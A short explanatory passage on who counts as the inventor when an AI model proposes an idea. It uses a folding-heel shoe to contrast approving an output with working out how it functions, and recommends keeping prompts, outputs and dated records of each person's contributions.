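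Approving an AI's idea doesn't by itself make a person its inventor. Suppose a model writes "a shoe with a heel that folds down", a product manager approves it, and an engineer works out a hinge that carries a person's weight. The one-line idea is probably too vague to count as a complete invention, and the engineer has a good claim to the hinge. But if the model describes the whole hinge in enough detail for a skilled shoemaker to build it, and the manager only approves it, it is hard to identify anything the manager conceived. The company might then be able to sell the product but have no one it can properly name as the inventor on a patent.

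The team should therefore keep the prompts, the model's output and dated notes of what each person changed. A log of approvals shows who chose the folding heel, but a patent examiner or a court would need to know who worked out how it folds.
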